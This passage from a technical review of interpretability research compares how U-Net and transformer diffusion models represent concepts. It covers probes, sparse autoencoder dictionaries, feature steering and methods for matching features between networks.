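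The measure is also sensitive to the set-up. When Kim and colleagues reduced the photographs from 512 to 256 pixels, the score of the DiT's block 14 rose from 9.05 to 10.06. That rise of 1.01 is more than twice the gap between the DiT and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The dictionaries also have many more features than Oxford-IIIT Pet has photographs (about 7,400), so some features may respond to only one or two pictures, and the rest of their top ten pictures would then be nearly arbitrary.

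The example images are more informative than the averages. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck features tended to group pets by position in the frame. Features in the second up-path block grouped them by breed, with clear examples for Keeshonds and Samoyeds. Features in the third up-path block responded to textures such as grass. In the DiT, block 14 had the most breed-specific features, and the blocks before and after it had less distinct features. Both networks seem to represent breeds most clearly at an intermediate stage, though Kim and colleagues found the DiT's breed features less distinct overall.

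### Whether transformers keep track of location

Kim and colleagues concluded from their colour maps of the activations that the DiT holds less spatially localised information than the U-Net. Results from other transformers cast doubt on whether this is true in general.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, used the fast version of FLUX.1 to locate objects in photographs. They fed it a noisy photograph and added tokens for words such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". These tokens pass through the text stream's weights and can attend to the image and to each other, but the image tokens ignore them, so they do not affect the picture. In each block, attention produces an output vector o_i for image position i and o_c for word c. The map for a word is

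m_c(i) = softmax over the words of (o_i · o_c)

averaged over the last ten double-stream blocks. Unlike a probe, this method needs no training, because it uses weights that the model already has.

The maps were tested on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. Maps from FLUX.1 scored 71.04%, while maps from the cross-attention layers of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2 scored 64.56% and 47.62%. FLUX.1, a transformer, therefore holds information about where objects are in an image.

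FLUX.1's higher score does not show that it holds more information than a U-Net, because the two models' maps were calculated differently. When Helbling and colleagues used plain cross-attention maps for FLUX.1 as well, it scored 59.90%, below SDXL. Within FLUX.1, comparing the value vectors instead of the attention outputs lowered the score from 71.04% to 29.68%. Kim and colleagues examined only the outputs of whole blocks, so they may have missed information that was readable elsewhere. Their DiT is also smaller than FLUX.1 and takes no text.

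Very large activations might explain the blurred maps. In *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined the transformers PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. In each, a few channels had values more than 100 times larger than the rest at every image position. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net, had no such channels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, channel 676 averaged −44.51 and hardly varied across the image, while the median channel had a magnitude of 0.21.

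Such a channel can make different parts of an image look alike. For example, two positions with activations (44, 2, 0) and (44, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1936/1940, or 0.998. Without the first channel, their similarity is 0.

Gan and colleagues reduced the large values with the scales and shifts that the transformer computes from the step and the prompt, and set the remaining outliers to zero. The maps then showed clear boundaries between objects and background. On a test of matching points between photographs, such as the left ear of two dogs, FLUX placed 67.1% of points correctly, Stable Diffusion 3.5 placed 64.6%, and an established method that uses a Stable Diffusion U-Net placed 57.7%.

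This fits what Kim and colleagues saw, but it may not be the cause. Their maps show the main directions of variation, which are usually found after subtracting each channel's average. A large channel that hardly varies, like the one in Stable Diffusion 3.5, would then have little effect on the map. The largest channels in FLUX vary more than ordinary ones, so they could dominate it. Gan and colleagues did not test the DiT that Kim and colleagues used.

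The large channels also contain spatial information. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) sorted image positions into two groups using only the 12 channels in FLUX.2 klein with the largest average values. The groups matched the outline of the main subject with an overlap score of about 0.5 at the best layer, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 smallest channels. This may be compatible with Gan and colleagues' finding that the one or two most extreme channels contain little local information, because the other ten or so could carry the layout.

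Studies disagree more about what the large channels do during generation. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) and *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) report that disrupting them damages fine detail but barely changes the content. Turri and colleagues found that setting the largest channels to zero also made the images match their prompts less well. They did this at every layer and denoising step, and the effect grew with the number of channels zeroed, so differences in method may explain some of the disagreement.

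### How information spreads over depth

A transformer keeps its grid size and width constant, so its neighbouring blocks probably hold more similar information than the stages of a U-Net do.

In *ReaDiT Guidance*, Mahajan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared SDXL with the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, using the same kind of colour maps as Kim and colleagues. SDXL's maps ranged from coarse layout to fine detail, while the last nine blocks of Stable Diffusion 3 gave nearly identical maps. They also fitted linear maps from one transformer block's activations to those of each other block, which predicted 70% of the variance on average (R² = 0.7). They gave no corresponding figure for SDXL, so only the colour maps support the contrast between the two designs.

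Mahajan and colleagues then trained a small network to predict depth, the distance of each point from the camera, from each block of Stable Diffusion 3 separately. They also trained a version on the last ten blocks together. In both the medium and the large model, single blocks gave a lower error than the ten combined. Ten blocks cannot contain less information than one of them, so the result must come from the training. They suggest that redundant inputs made the learned weights unstable. The experiment shows that one block is enough to predict depth well, but the other blocks may still hold information about other things.

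Kim and colleagues' label spreads differ less between the two designs. They ranged from 8.59 to 9.90 across four layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 9.05 to 10.18 across five blocks of the DiT. By this measure, breed information varies about as much with depth in the transformer as in the U-Net.

Transformer blocks also become less alike during training, so their similarity is not a fixed property of transformers. In *DiverseDiT*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the blocks of a small transformer as it trained on ImageNet, using CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotations and changes of scale. The blocks grew steadily more different between 5,000 and 450,000 training steps. They then encouraged these differences with an extra loss term and with long connections from early blocks to late ones, similar to a U-Net's skip connections. For the largest model, these changes lowered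 the FID at 400,000 training steps from 17.43 to 12.42.

An older result compares each block's activations across denoising steps, rather than comparing different blocks with each other. In *Faster Diffusion*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) treated the first 18 of the DiT's 28 blocks as an encoder because their activations changed little from one step to the next. They found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion, where the down path changed much less between steps than the up path. Reusing the early activations for several steps made sampling 41% faster in Stable Diffusion and 34% faster in the DiT.

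Depth also matters for where the prompt takes effect. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied this in PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, all transformers. For text token j and image position i, they measured the size of the update that the token contributes through attention:

cont(i, j) = ‖ Σ_h a_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h ‖

Here a_h is the attention weight in head h, v_h(j) is the token's value vector and W_h is the head's output matrix. They averaged this over image positions, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks by the result. To check the ranking, they generated an image from a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" but gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral version, "a character walking through a desert". If Batman disappeared from the image, those blocks had been supplying the information about him.

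SANA concentrated most concepts in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. The spread also varied by concept. In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four of the 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists, but removing Van Gogh's style required changing it in about 12. In FLUX, animals were spread over more blocks than celebrities or copyrighted characters, so "Samoyed" would probably be among the harder concepts to locate. Transformers can evidently differ a good deal in how they spread a concept across their blocks, so a contrast between one U-Net and one transformer may not hold for other pairs.

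### What probe accuracy leaves open

Two probes with the same accuracy can classify individual photographs differently. The probes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the DiT are each 88.61% accurate, so each misclassifies 11.39% of the photographs. The share that both classify correctly could be anywhere from 77.22%, if their errors never overlap, to 88.61%, if they misclassify the same photographs. Comparing their predictions photograph by photograph would show how much the errors overlap and whether the two networks confuse the same breeds.

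Even if probes on two networks made identical predictions, the networks could have different features. One network might have a feature for each breed, while the other might have features for coat length, ear shape and muzzle, from which a probe could predict the breed. Both probes could be perfect, but only the first network would have a Samoyed feature to match or remove. Removing the long-coat feature from the second would also change many other dogs.

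A probe can also find information that the network never uses. This is fairly easy to test with a linear probe, because researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations and let the network finish the image. If the finished image still shows a Samoyed, the network did not need that direction at that layer. The convolutional probe of Kim and colleagues combines many directions nonlinearly, so there is no single direction to remove, and the probe's accuracy does not show whether either network uses the breed information to draw the dog.

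## Training a sparse dictionary on each network

A sparse autoencoder could reveal whether a network has a single feature for Samoyeds or separate features for white fur, pointed ears and a curled tail, whereas a probe can find only what its labels describe. But the autoencoder's dictionary depends on how it is trained as well as on the network, and researchers who studied U-Nets trained their autoencoders differently from those who studied transformers.

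Among the U-Nets, Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, and Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025). Among the transformers, *TIDE* studied PixArt-α, and Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues studied FLUX.1 Schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1, in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025). In *D-Scope* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained 150 dictionaries on two transformers that need only one denoising step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt (Nitro for short).

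| Model | Design | Activations | Denoising steps | Features per dictionary | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | U-Net | Updates of 4 blocks | One | Mostly 5,120 | 5 to 160 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | Updates of 3 blocks | Three, each with its own dictionary | 5,120 | 10 or 20 |
| PixArt-α | Transformer | Activations of 28 layers | Many, with one dictionary per layer | Up to 73,728 | 5% |
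| FLUX.1 Schnell | Transformer | Residual stream at 4 places | One | 64,000 in the main evaluation | 64 |
| SANA-Sprint and Nitro | Transformer | Residual stream after 5 blocks | One | 18,432 | 64 in the TopK version |

### Choices that affect the comparison

Both U-Net teams trained their dictionaries on the updates that blocks add to the residual stream, while Shabalin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used the running totals. Suppose block 5 of a network writes a Samoyed feature and no later block changes it. A dictionary trained on the total after block 18 can contain this feature, but one trained on block 18's update cannot. A concept could therefore appear in a transformer's dictionary and be missing from a U-Net's solely because the dictionaries were trained on different quantities. Surkov and colleagues also trained a dictionary on the update of one FLUX.1 block, which allows a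 closer comparison with the U-Nets, but they illustrated its features only with example images.

The choice of layer matters just as much. Surkov and colleagues switched off SDXL Turbo's cross-attention blocks one at a time and chose the four that affected the image most. Tinaz and colleagues used the bottleneck and the nearest block on either side. Xu and colleagues used five evenly spaced blocks, from block 2 to block 26. In one series of Nitro dictionaries, 0.5% of features at block 2 were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images, compared with 52.2% at block 14 and 99.5% at block 26. A researcher who looked only at block 2 might conclude that Nitro has hardly any visual features.

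Each image position also covers more of the picture in the SDXL Turbo blocks (1/256) than in Nitro (1/4,096). Attention lets each position use information from the rest of the image, but a feature that spans a dog's head in one network may still correspond to several smaller features in the other.

Most of these dictionaries come from a single denoising step that starts from pure noise. A one-step generator has to settle the layout, objects and textures in one pass, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 spreads this work over 50 steps. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the beginning, middle and end of the process, so features from different stages are not directly comparable. SAeUron, a method for removing concepts, instead uses one dictionary for all steps. *TIDE* also shares a dictionary across steps, but first adjusts each activation x according to the step t:

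x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network computes the scale and shift. On captioned photographs not used in training, this adjustment lowered the mean squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102.

Normalisation can decide whether a dictionary has many usable features at all. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

EV = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

which is 1 when the reconstruction x̂ is perfect. On raw FLUX.1 activations, Shabalin and colleagues could get an explained variance above 60%, but more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning that they almost never became active. Most of the variance lay in a few dozen directions, and the surviving features were concentrated there.

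They reduced the share of dead features to less than 30% by whitening the activations. They rotated the activations so that the main directions of variation became separate coordinates, then centred each coordinate and divided it by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Before whitening, an error of half a standard deviation adds 2,500 to the squared error in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. After whitening, it adds 0.25 in both, so learning features for the second direction can reduce the training error as much as learning features for the first. Surkov and colleagues did not whiten their U-Net updates, so their dictionaries and the FLUX.1 dictionaries were trained to minimise different errors.

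A dictionary's width and sparsity affect both how well it reconstructs activations and how detailed its features are. When Surkov and colleagues widened the dictionary for one SDXL Turbo block from 640 to 5,120 features, keeping ten active, explained variance rose from 62.8% to 73.7%. With 20 active, it reached 78.8%. A wider dictionary may also split a general dog feature into breeds, so using 64,000 features for FLUX.1 could make it seem to draw finer distinctions than SDXL Turbo. *TIDE* uses the widest dictionary of those compared here. If its 5% refers to the share of features active for each token, about 3,700 features together describe an activation of 4,608 numbers, so the representation is hardly sparse.

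Training images determine which concepts a dictionary can learn. A collection with very few Samoyeds is unlikely to produce a Samoyed feature, even if the network represents the breed. Surkov and colleagues generated images from 1.5 million web captions, which gave them 384 million activations per block. Tinaz and colleagues used 200,000 captions from the same collection, and Xu and colleagues used 475,000 from a related one. *TIDE* instead adds noise to 80,000 captioned photographs.

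### Features in the U-Nets

Surkov and colleagues assigned roles to three of SDXL Turbo's blocks. A block on the down path seems to set the composition, and its features respond to things such as sneakers, glasses and spectator seating. The first block they studied on the up path adds details such as collars or an animal's lower jaw, and the next adds colour, texture and lighting. The middle block's role remained unclear because changing its features had only subtle effects. None of the dictionaries had dead features.

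Their measurements suggest that the features are specific. Images that strongly activated the same feature in the composition block had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images generated from the same prompt. Images that strongly activated the same individual neuron in that block averaged 0.65. The blocks also differed in how locally their features acted. Strongly suppressing a feature in the style block changed the picture nearly five times as much where the feature was active as where it was not, compared with about 1.3 times as much in the composition block.

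To test the effects of features more systematically, they built an editing benchmark called RIEBench. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig". SDXL Turbo generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation model outlines the animals. For each feature f, let s_f be its average activation inside an outline. Its importance for turning the bunny into a pig is

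γ_f = s_f(pig) / Σ s(pig) − s_f(bunny) / Σ s(bunny)

where the sums run over all features. The edit adds the highest-ranked features to the bunny's generation and subtracts the lowest-ranked ones. A good edit makes the image match the new prompt without changing it more than necessary, so they measured both CLIP similarity to the new prompt and LPIPS, a perceptual distance, from the original image.

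Surkov and colleagues compared the features with individual neurons and with a simpler method that transfers the whole activation. In eight of nine edit categories, edits made with features matched the new prompt better for a given amount of change. The exception was deleting objects, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The 296 examples were favourable cases, because the researchers had checked by hand that both images matched their prompts and that the outlines were correct.

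The edits most often used features from the style block to change colour, material, background and style, and features from the detail block for the other categories. Few features came from the composition block, perhaps because both images start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions hardly differ. The composition block did have strong effects when Surkov and colleagues steered it by hand.

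Tinaz and colleagues studied when concepts appear during generation. They labelled each feature with the objects whose outlines matched its active region, then used the labels to predict where objects would be in the finished image. At the first of the 50 steps, features in the bottleneck predicted the outlines with an overlap score of about 0.26, although the network's output showed nothing recognisable yet. Halfway through generation, the layout was mostly settled.

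They then edited images at each stage. In one test they tried to move an object into a chosen quarter of the picture, which would succeed 25% of the time by chance. In another they tried to change the style by adding a feature for cartoons, paintings or beaches.

| | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quarter | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Image closer to the chosen style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
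| Overall change in the style test (LPIPS) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

The style test is lenient because it counts any increase in CLIP similarity as a success. Early style edits mainly rearranged the scene, and late ones changed only minor textures. The middle was the best time to change the style while keeping the layout.

Layout edits at the beginning needed ten times the strength of those in the middle. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypasses the edit through the U-Net's skip connections and through the unprompted run that guidance requires. They expect transformers to avoid the skip-connection problem. But a transformer's later blocks still receive the prompt, so information about an object may bypass an edit there too.

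### Features in the transformers

*TIDE* reports features at three levels in PixArt-α: spatial relations such as near and far, classes such as eagles or Rococo buildings, and parts such as beaks and windows. To find them, *TIDE* averaged the activations from the second-to-last layer over 1,000 images containing a chosen concept, then looked for the image tokens most similar to this average. This procedure can show that a concept is present, but because it starts from a chosen concept, it does not estimate how many features in the dictionary have a clear meaning.

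The *TIDE* preprint also shows edits that remove Rococo ornament from a building or gradually make a boy look older. According to the preprint, the quality of these edits does not yet match that of highly optimised editing methods. These are individual examples, so there is no success rate to compare with the U-Net results.

Shabalin and colleagues tested FLUX.1 features in bulk. They asked a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to describe what a feature's most activating images had in common, then to judge from the description whether other images belonged with them. The descriptions worked better for dictionary features than for individual neurons.

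Steering was less reliable. A feature for anime style changed an image generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not one generated from "A person". Subtracting a feature could remove only small details. The researchers steered only the first five of seven steps because steering all seven left visible artefacts. They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related to it.

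This may be another difference between FLUX.1 and SDXL, where Surkov and colleagues could add tiger texture to a pirate's face. But they also steered FLUX.1 successfully, using a dictionary trained on updates and adding a feature after every layer from layer 18 onwards. Shabalin and colleagues added a feature only at the layer where they had trained the dictionary, so the limits they found may partly reflect their method.

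### Good reconstruction with few features in use

Xu and colleagues compared three kinds of sparse autoencoder on five blocks of each transformer, with five ways of preparing the activations. Besides TopK, they used L1, which penalises the sum of the feature activations, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature. They measured utilisation, the share of features that became active at least once in the last 256,000 training tokens, and coverage, the share of 184 sampled features that were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images.

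Utilisation and coverage can be very low even when reconstruction is nearly perfect. At block 2 of Nitro, one TopK dictionary had an explained variance of 0.9997. Its utilisation was 1.5%, or about 280 of 18,432 features, and only one of the 184 sampled features met the standard for coverage.

This is possible partly because Xu and colleagues calculate explained variance by pooling the values from all tokens and channels before computing the variance. A channel with a large constant value then adds to Var(x), even though it carries no information about the image. Take activations with two channels, where the first is always 44 and the second is +1 or −1 equally often. The pooled variance is 484.5. A dictionary with no active features can reproduce the 44 with its bias b and set the second channel to 0. The variance of its error is 0.5, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.5/484.5, or about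 0.999, even though it has lost everything that varies between images. Computing the variance within each channel instead would give a score of 0.

Real transformers have such channels, including the one that Gan and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 3.5. A few directions with very large variance, as in FLUX.1, can have a similar effect.

Xu and colleagues found that utilisation rose in every matched comparison when b started at the average activation, which lets the features mainly represent the differences between tokens. For TopK at block 14 of Nitro, utilisation rose from 65.5% to 95.5%. At block 2 it reached only 7.4%, so the constant part of the activations was probably not the only cause of low utilisation there.

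In all 30 matched comparisons, block 26 had lower explained variance but higher utilisation than the shallower block 2. The higher explained variance in Nitro (99.97%, compared with 74% in SDXL Turbo) therefore does not show that sparse features describe the transformer better.

Counts of unused features are also hard to compare. Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as unused if it stayed inactive for 10 million training examples, while Xu and colleagues used a window of about 256,000. Suppose that a feature is active for one token in a million, independently of the others. It has about a 77% chance of staying inactive for 256,000 tokens, but almost no chance of staying inactive for 10 million. A rare but genuine feature could therefore count as unused in Nitro but not in SDXL Turbo.

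Low utilisation also limits steering. For each feature, Xu and colleagues collected the 64 image patches that activated it most and averaged their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a network that maps images and text into the same space. To turn a dress red, they subtracted the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and chose the feature whose average embedding best matched the difference. They added that feature's direction to the tokens covering the dress at every denoising step.

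Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 edits of colour, material, texture and similar properties. They scored each edit by the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the requested description. As a reference, they also steered with the full difference between the activations for the original image and those for an image generated from the target prompt. The best single features achieved 86% of the reference's gain on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the steering strength that gave the highest score in each case.

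The three weakest dictionaries on each model also had the fewest searchable features, but beyond a certain point, more features did not help. On SANA-Sprint, an L1 dictionary with 15,754 searchable features had an average gain of 0.0334, compared with 0.0317 for a TopK dictionary with 18,298. A feature can also respond to the right patches without having a clean effect when added. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" improved the gain for every dictionary but did not consistently reduce changes to the rest of the picture.

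### Reusing a dictionary on the teacher of a distilled model

A trained dictionary can sometimes work on a second model without retraining. Surkov and colleagues trained dictionaries on SDXL Turbo in one-step mode, then applied them to its four-step mode and to SDXL base, the model Turbo was distilled from. Across 100 generated images, explained variance stayed high throughout denoising. Features such as tiger texture also had the expected effects in SDXL base.

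Steering SDXL base did need one change, because it uses guidance and Turbo does not. If c is the prediction with the prompt and u is the prediction without it, the guided prediction is

u + w · (c − u)

where w sets the strength. Suppose that adding a feature shifts a prediction by δ. Adding it to both runs shifts the result by only δ, because the change cancels in the difference. Adding it only to the run with the prompt gives w·δ, and also subtracting it from the other run gives (2w − 1)·δ. For w = 5, the three shifts are δ, 5δ and 9δ. This is a simplification, since a real network does not respond linearly, but it fits what Surkov and colleagues saw. The tiger texture was invisible when they added it to both runs, even at double strength, and worked best when they added it to one and subtracted it from the other.

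Xu and colleagues have better measurements for a transformer. They used the dictionaries trained on SANA-Sprint to steer SANA, its teacher. The average gain over 15 dictionaries was 0.0306 on SANA-Sprint and 0.0284 on SANA, or 79% and 82% of the gain from the reference that uses full activations. Edits disturbed the rest of the picture more in SANA than in SANA-Sprint. This was also true of the reference, which uses no dictionary, so the extra disturbance probably has little to do with reusing the dictionaries.

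For FLUX.1, Surkov and colleagues show examples in which features learned on Schnell also steer Dev, a version that needs more steps. In all three cases, the two models have the same design. A distilled model also usually starts from its teacher's weights, so the two models' feature directions have a common origin. A U-Net and a transformer share neither a design nor starting weights, so these results are not evidence that a dictionary trained on one could work on the other.

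### Concepts reported in both designs

The table below gives examples of features and successful edits from the five studies. A dash means the examples considered here include none of that concept for that design, though the network may still represent it.

| Kind of concept | U-Nets | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Sneakers, glasses | Hats, eagles |
| Parts of objects | Collars, animal jaws | Beaks, windows |
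| Materials and textures | Wood, tiger stripes | Wood |
| Colour and light | Blue and orange tones, shadows | Red, shadows |
| Style | Cartoon, painting | Anime, Rococo |
| Distance from the viewer | — | Near, far |
| Place in the frame, whatever it contains | Corners, edges | — |

The two dashes probably reflect differences between the methods more than differences between the networks. *TIDE* deliberately searched for near and far, while the U-Net teams labelled many of their features with captions or detected objects, which seldom mention distance. U-Nets do hold information about depth. Marigold, a depth estimator cited in the *TIDE* preprint, is fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the corner and edge features are a by-product of training. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active, so when an image has too few meaningful ones, the autoencoder may fill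 the remaining places with features that only reduce the reconstruction error.

Changing the dictionary method can produce a similar contrast within one network. Shabalin and colleagues also built FLUX.1 dictionaries with ITDA, which uses selected activations as feature directions instead of learning them. Their sparse autoencoders mostly gave concrete objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA mostly gave general attributes such as colours and textures. If they had used one method on a U-Net and the other on a transformer, this contrast would have looked like a difference between architectures.

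The rows with examples on both sides are also hard to interpret. Tinaz and colleagues expect transformers and U-Nets to learn similar concepts, because they think concepts come mainly from the denoising task and much less from the network's design. They did not test this on a transformer. The table fits their view, but large dictionaries would produce such overlaps even if their features were unrelated. Suppose there are 1,000 easily named kinds of picture and each feature responds to one of them at random. A dictionary with 5,120 features would miss a given kind with probability 0.999^5120, or about 0.6%, and one with 18,432 features would miss almost none. A researcher could then find a matching pair of example images for more than 99% of the kinds.

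The most activating images also show only the top of a feature's range. For example, suppose a set of ten photographs has three of Samoyeds, four of snow and three of other things. A U-Net feature has activations of 10, 9 and 8 on the Samoyeds and 0 on everything else. A transformer feature has the same activations on the Samoyeds, but also 7 on each snow scene. Their top three images are identical, so in two separate papers they would look like the same Samoyed feature. But their correlation over all ten photographs is only about 0.63, and suppressing the transformer feature might remove snow as well as dogs. Researchers can see the difference only if they run both networks on the same images and compare the weak activations as well as the strong ones.

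## Matching features between two dictionaries

If a U-Net's dictionary contains a Samoyed feature, researchers can look for its counterpart in a transformer by running both networks on the same photographs and comparing how strongly the features respond. The share of features with a counterpart means little by itself, because even two dictionaries trained on the same network differ in many features, and some features match by chance. A comparison of architectures therefore needs both a seed baseline, which is the match between two dictionaries that differ only in their random initialisation, and a chance baseline, which is the match that remains after researchers shuffle the photographs.

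### Why cosine similarity fails across networks

Within one network, researchers usually compare two feature directions by their cosine similarity. This is undefined between networks of different widths, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the DiT. Padding the shorter direction with zeros would not help, because the coordinates in one network do not correspond to those in the other.

Even when two networks have the same width, cosine similarity can match the wrong features. Suppose one network stores fur length in its first coordinate and ear shape in its second, while another stores them the other way round. The two fur directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, although both represent fur length. The first network's fur direction and the second's ear direction have a cosine of 1.

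Researchers can run the same 10,000 photographs through each network. Each feature then has a list of 10,000 activations, one per photograph, and researchers can compare these lists directly across networks.

### From photographs to matched pairs

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the DiT make a convenient pair because both work on latents from the same VAE. A comparison could go as follows:

1. Encode each photograph, add noise and give both networks the same noisy latent. The noise levels have to match, so step 200 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 goes with roughly step 163 of the DiT. The U-Net gets an empty prompt and the DiT gets its "no class" label, so that neither receives the breed as an input.
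2. Bring the features to the same grid. For a 256×256 photograph, the DiT has 16×16 tokens in every block, while the U-Net's grids range from 32×32 to 4×4. A U-Net layer with a 16×16 grid lines up directly. For an 8×8 layer, average each DiT feature's activations over squares of 2×2 tokens.
3. Correlate every feature of one dictionary with every feature of the other. For features i and j with activations a_i and b_j, the correlation over all photographs and positions is r_ij = cov(a_i, b_j) / (sd(a_i) · sd(b_j)).
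4. Pair the features and count the pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7.

SDXL and FLUX.1 cannot receive the same noise because SDXL's latent has 4 channels and FLUX.1's has 16. To compare them, researchers would have to average over several draws of noise for each photograph and match the ratio of noise to image. A noise weight of 0.5 on older schedules like SDXL's corresponds to t = 0.37 on FLUX.1's straight path. Even at the same ratio, noise may hide different details in the two latents.

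The pairing in the last step can follow two rules, which this small example with invented correlations illustrates:

| | Transformer feature 1 | Transformer feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| U-Net feature B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Under the nearest-partner rule, A and B both match feature 1. One-to-one matching chooses the pairing with the highest total, which the Hungarian algorithm can find without trying every possibility. It pairs A with feature 2 and B with feature 1 for a total of 1.65, whereas pairing A with feature 1 and B with feature 2 would total 1.00. The two rules can give very different counts of matched features when the dictionaries differ in size. If a U-Net dictionary has 5,120 features and a transformer dictionary has 18,432, one-to-one matching leaves at least 72% of the transformer's features without a partner, however similar the networks are.

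### What whole-layer scores ignore

Many studies skip the dictionaries and compute a single similarity score for two layers. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two layers, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, is in its linear form

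CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. CKA is high if pairs of images that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the activations does not change it. CKA is therefore exactly 1 for the two linear networks described earlier, one of which stored the sum and difference of the other's hidden values, although only one of them has a unit for the broad pattern alone.

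High-variance patterns also dominate the CKA score. Suppose two layers share one pattern with variance 100, and each has ten other patterns with variance 1 that are unrelated to those in the other layer. With enough images, CKA is 100² / (100² + 10), or 0.999, although ten of the eleven patterns in each layer have no counterpart in the other.

At the other extreme, SVCCA keeps only the main directions of variation in each layer, up to a chosen share of the variance. It then finds the combinations of these directions that correlate best between the two layers, and averages their correlations. The score doesn't depend on how much of the variance each remaining direction accounts for. Kornblith and colleagues proved that without the first step, every layer with at least as many dimensions as there are images gets the same score, whatever it represents.

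The third common score, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the k most similar images to each image in each layer, then averages the share that the two layers' lists have in common. It ignores distances, so two layers can get a perfect score even if one places all dogs close together and the other spreads them out.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that none of the three scores identifies which features two networks share. They distinguish being able to translate one model's activations into the other's from having concepts that correspond one to one, which researchers often treat as the same property. In their experiments, training for one did not reliably produce the other.

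### Two dictionaries from the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on language models, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so their features can be compared by cosine similarity. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions (the rows of W_enc) and once on the decoder directions (the columns of W_dec). They counted a feature as shared only if both runs chose the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

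The dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small model, had 32,768 features each and shared only 42% of them. Those for Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 features each and shared 30%. In further experiments on Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with wider dictionaries and with more features active at once, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries. Across nine seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary. Many of the unmatched features had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

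In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They found a higher figure, with a feature reappearing in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average. Their looser rule, which required only that some decoder direction have a cosine of at least 0.7, may explain some of the gap, but the two studies also used different models and dictionary sizes. The choice between nearest partners and one-to-one matching explains little of the gap, since it made almost no difference in either study when both dictionaries were the same size, as they always were.

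Most of the GPT-2 features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The features in this smaller group were active less often, and removing them harmed the reconstruction less. As a group, however, they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. For example, one dictionary could use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another could use (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so no feature matches at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets are perpendicular and span the same space. A low match rate between a U-Net and a transformer could likewise mean that the dictionaries divide up the same information differently.

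Published match rates are hard to compare because papers define a match differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest partner, the share of features for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and the strict count of Paulo and Belrose. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the strict count at several thresholds.

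### Whether matched features do the same thing

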